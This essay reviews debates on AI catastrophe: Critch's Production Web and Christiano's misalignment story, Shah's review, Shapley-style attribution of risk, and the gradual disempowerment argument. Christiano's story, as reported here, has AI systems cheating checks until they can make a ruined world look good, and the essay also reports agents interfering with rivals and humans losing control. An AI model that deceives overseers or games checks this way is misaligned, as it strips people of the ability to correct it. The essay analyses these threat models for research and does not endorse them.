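By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed that competition pushes companies to produce and invest, that the disaster in the story would involve a failure to bargain, and that aligned systems don't automatically bargain well. Both also thought that better alignment methods would ease the trade-off between safety and speed. They still disagreed about how much an owner loses by keeping its systems answerable to people once good methods exist. Christiano thought any large loss would come from poor alignment methods, and Critch thought much of it would come from the difficulty of coordinating with rivals.

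One reader suggested telling these possibilities apart by how much work it takes to check a system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days and boards skip even that, the problem is competition. If a proper check takes a large part of the effort that went into building the system, the problem is alignment.

### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Christiano soon published a story of his own, in which developers train AI systems to achieve results that people will judge to be good. The systems sometimes cheat, and people respond with better sensors and stricter checks. As the systems do more of the work, the checks fall behind, until the systems can make a ruined world look like a good one. Christiano stressed that each system in his story is misaligned, rather than trying to help people and failing because of the others.

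Rohin Shah reviewed the two stories together in his newsletter on alignment research. He found them very similar, although Critch presented his as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented his as a failure of alignment. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that both failures make the stories plausible, and that the stories would no longer be very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe.

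If Shah is right, we cannot divide responsibility for the disaster between the two accounts in the usual way. Suppose these invented figures are the chances of a catastrophe under four conditions.

| | Competitive incentives unchanged | Competitive incentives fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation unchanged | 40% | 10% |
| Delegation fixed | 8% | 1% |

Fixing delegation alone removes 32 of the 40 percentage points, so an advocate of the delegation account can attribute 80% of the risk to poor delegation. Fixing incentives alone removes 30 points, so an advocate of the incentive account can attribute 75% to incentives. Both calculations are correct, but the shares add up to 155% because most of the risk arises only when both failures are present, and both advocates count it.

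People with phenylketonuria, for example, inherit an inability to process phenylalanine, which is found in most protein, and without treatment this damages their brains in childhood. A special diet started soon after birth prevents most of the damage. The same damage can therefore be attributed almost entirely to either genes or diet.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, forces the shares to add up by averaging each remedy's contribution over every possible order of applying them. Fixing delegation removes 32 points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, for an average of 20.5. Fixing incentives removes 30 or 7, for an average of 18.5. The averages add up to 39 points, the total that the two remedies can remove together. Critch mentioned this method when he predicted that if humanity survives, it will be mostly because of progress on bargaining and governance. The method divides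 credit fairly, but it doesn't predict how much either remedy would remove next, which depends on whether the other is already in place.

If instead fixing delegation alone cut the risk from 40% to 25%, fixing incentives alone cut it to 16%, and fixing both cut it to 1%, delegation would account for 37.5% of the risk and incentives for 60%. These shares would add up to nearly all of it, so it would make sense to ask which cause mattered more. If either remedy alone left the risk at 38% but both together cut it to 1%, each would seem to account for only 5%, and someone who tested one remedy at a time might wrongly give up on both.

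Kanchi's experiment with rival software agents came closest to the pattern Shah described, because interference was common only when the agents competed and the system also advertised the option to interfere. The experiment used a small simulated workplace, so it shows that the pattern can occur but is weak evidence of how common it is.

The invented figures also clear up an apparent contradiction in Critch's position. He wrote that remedies of both kinds are "arguably necessary", yet he agreed with Shah that removing either failure would make the story implausible. In the table, either remedy alone removes most of the risk but still leaves 8% or 10%, which is far too high when the harm is human extinction. Using both reduces the risk to 1%.

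### Two true answers to different questions

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened rather than something else, and often leave the "something else" unstated. In his best-known example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton steals instead of living honestly. Sutton's answer is true, but it explains why he robs banks instead of, say, grocery shops.

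Garfinkel also considers a rabbit that a fox has eaten. One explanation is where the fox and the rabbit were just before the chase, and another is that the area was full of foxes. Their positions explain why this fox caught the rabbit at that moment. But if the rabbit had taken a different path, another fox would probably have caught it, so the number of foxes better explains why the rabbit didn't live longer.

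Explanations of the Uber crash divide in the same way. The car hit Elaine Herzberg instead of stopping because its software kept losing track of her and its operator was looking at a phone. A car with those faults and only one person in it was on a public road partly because Uber wanted to run more cars and Arizona's rules were light. An investigator can accept both explanations. ARCHES also allows for both, since its two tiers place the unsafe race behind the deployment failure.

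In *Program Explanation* (1990), Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described how explanations at different levels can both be true of one event. Suppose that water boiling in a closed flask cracks the glass. A process explanation identifies the molecule that struck the glass hard enough to start the crack. A program explanation is that the water was boiling, which made it almost certain that some molecule would do so. From the program explanation, we also learn that the glass would have cracked even if that molecule had been somewhere else.

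Robust agent-agnostic processes can explain why an outcome was likely without explaining why a particular actor brought it about. In Critch's story, competition doesn't force any particular board to stop meeting, but it makes it almost certain that some board will. Critch compares the two ways of looking at the Production Web to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other.

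Critch makes the same point with a story called Flash War, in which two countries deter each other by promising all-out retaliation for any attack. In one version a faulty detection system launches the retaliation automatically, and in another it misleads officials who have public orders to retaliate. An engineer would call the war an accident and repair the detector, and a diplomat would blame the practice of answering threats with threats. Critch says both labels can apply, and each suggests a way to make the war less likely.

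A program explanation can still be false. The boiling water explains the crack only because plenty of other molecules could have caused it. Competition explains a harm in this way only if another actor takes the place of one that holds back, which is close to the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed for structural risk. The lorry makers meet this condition, because hauliers would buy from a rival if one of them held back. The fund in the flash crash doesn't, because no rival was about to make the same sale. Anyone who says the two accounts merely describe different levels still has to show that both are true in each case.

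### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts compete when both answer the same question, most importantly what would happen if people fixed one failure and left the other alone. If developers learned to make any one system serve its owner well while competition stayed as fierce as before, Christiano's argument implies that most of the danger would disappear, as it does in the table, where the risk falls from 40% to 8%. Critch's argument implies that much of it would remain, because boards would still tell these systems to hurry. He gave no figure, but if the remaining risk were 30%, at most one of the two forecasts could be right.

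The answer also affects where the next researcher or the next million pounds should go. Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone will fix delegation anyway, because companies want products that obey their owners, and a 20% chance that someone will fix incentives. Suppose also that the two outcomes are independent and the other figures are unchanged. The table below shows the overall risk and how far it falls if extra work raises either chance by one percentage point.

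| Risk if only delegation is fixed | Overall risk | Fall in risk from extra work on delegation | Fall in risk from extra work on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 14.8% | 0.27 points | 0.14 points |
| 30% | 27.1% | 0.10 points | 0.29 points |

If the figure is 8%, a point on delegation is worth about twice as much as a point on incentives, but if it is 30%, a point on incentives is worth three times as much. So the disagreement between the two accounts would change where the money goes, even though it looked academic when they were explaining a past disaster.

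Critch encouraged new researchers to study cooperation mainly because few people worried about extinction were doing so, while the richest companies in the world were already trying to make their systems do what they want. Christiano answered that in the Production Web those companies try and fail, so extra help would be valuable. The table is compatible with both points. Even at 8%, work on incentives would be the better investment if the same money raised the chance of fixing them by three points and the chance of fixing delegation by only one. But the figures also weaken Critch's argument a little. The more likely companies are to fix delegation without help, the less risk a remedy to competition can remove, unless a large risk remains once delegation is fixed.

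Shah guessed that technical alignment research was more valuable at the time, but thought it mattered much more which subject a given person found more interesting. He later said Critch had convinced him that settling the comparison wasn't that important. Choosing by interest is sensible for someone deciding on a career, but it helps less with a government's budget, since a government can hire people with either interest.

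The calculation treats the two repairs as independent, and they probably aren't. Competing owners may choose to give their agents distorted goals, as in strategic delegation, and developers may use a safety gain to add capability, as the trade-off models predict. In both cases competition would undo part of the repair to delegation, and the true figure would be nearer 30% than 8%. Repairing delegation may also make competition easier to repair. If a new method makes it easy to keep a system answerable, a board gives up less by keeping its meetings, and boards can more easily reach an agreement with each other. Critch granted that easier alignment would make the dangerous trade-off less tempting.

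### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, extended the argument from companies to whole societies. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the influence people have over the economy, culture and the state. Some of it is explicit, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The rest is implicit and exists because these systems can't function without people. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, even if it doesn't care about them.

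AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken both sorts of influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become permanent even if no system seizes power and no ability appears suddenly. This mechanism fits the incentive account, since organisations that keep relying on people may fall behind. The delegation account also helps explain the loss, because nobody designed the economy to need workers, and so nobody is responsible for replacing that safeguard when it disappears.

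*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic's rough notes, takes a position close to Christiano's. The critic finds that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. People would stop earning wages, but if AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the human owners of the companies and machines. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. AI might produce most culture, but human customers would decide what succeeded.

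The leaders of a few dominant countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers and few people to negotiate with, so the critic doubts they would compete until they lost everything. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This would be little comfort to anyone outside the small group of owners. The critic acknowledges that competition could concentrate power without anyone trying to seize it, and calls this importantly different from a coup. So the objection changes who gets hurt more than it changes how harm comes about without a culpable actor.

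Kulveit replied that it depends on what "aligned" means. He agreed that the danger would vanish if aligned AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. If it instead does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts without doing anything outrageous, he thinks the danger remains, because AI systems working for institutions will serve the institutions instead of the people nominally in charge. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a good deal of say over their customs revenue, but the present king has practically none, although officials still collect it in his name.

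Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and Parliament's supporters drove James II from the throne. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders than a slow drift. The objection weakens the analogy but doesn't answer Kulveit's question about alignment. If a government's AI serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and if it serves "the state", no particular person may be able to correct it. ARCHES left open when an institution is organised enough to count as a single principal, and the answer determines whether solving single/single delegation protects anyone in this case.

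One defender of the paper also raised the competitive disadvantage of keeping people in charge of AI. The defender imagined two teams of people and AI systems, in which the more powerful team survives each week. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as it can. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep B's people in charge. The defender expected Team A to win and its people to lose control.

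A critic replied that both teams might survive, and that an aligned AI could pursue power for B as hard as A's did while letting B's people decide what to do with the results. If nobody had solved alignment yet, B might have to stop for a month to work on it. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. After a month's delay, B is still ahead in a third of cases. If the month's work succeeds half the time, B wins safely in one case in six, which is much worse than the even chance it started with, but B needs the delay only once.

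A lasting disadvantage of this kind matters much more than a single delay. If both teams double their wealth every year, a one-month delay leaves B with 94% of A's wealth, however long the competition lasts. If B instead always grows 10% more slowly than A, it has 40% of A's wealth by the time A has grown 10,000-fold, after about 13 years, and it keeps falling further behind. The critic believes that alignment mostly involves a single delay. The defender expects the disadvantage to persist, because proving that a system is trustworthy will stay expensive even if it is, and people willing to skip the proof will move faster.

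*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, suggests how such a loss might begin. People who work with AI may produce results that differ from what people working alone would value, but win the market anyway because they produce them more cheaply. More of the work that matters to society would then drift away from human values, with competition spreading the harm caused by poor delegation. This link between small lapses and a large one is only proposed, and the study distinguishes the lapses it examined from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

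*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different step in gradual scenarios, the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs a defence, because companies can build better systems only while they have investment, electricity and chips, and a society with failing institutions might not be able to supply them.

The rough notes also argue that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. People would have time to understand a slow change and could use better AI to respond to it, whereas a sudden takeover or coup might leave no second chance. This is a reasonable way to set priorities as long as people notice the change while their votes, money or labour still give them influence. In the Production Web, people understood what the companies were doing only when it was too late to shut them down.
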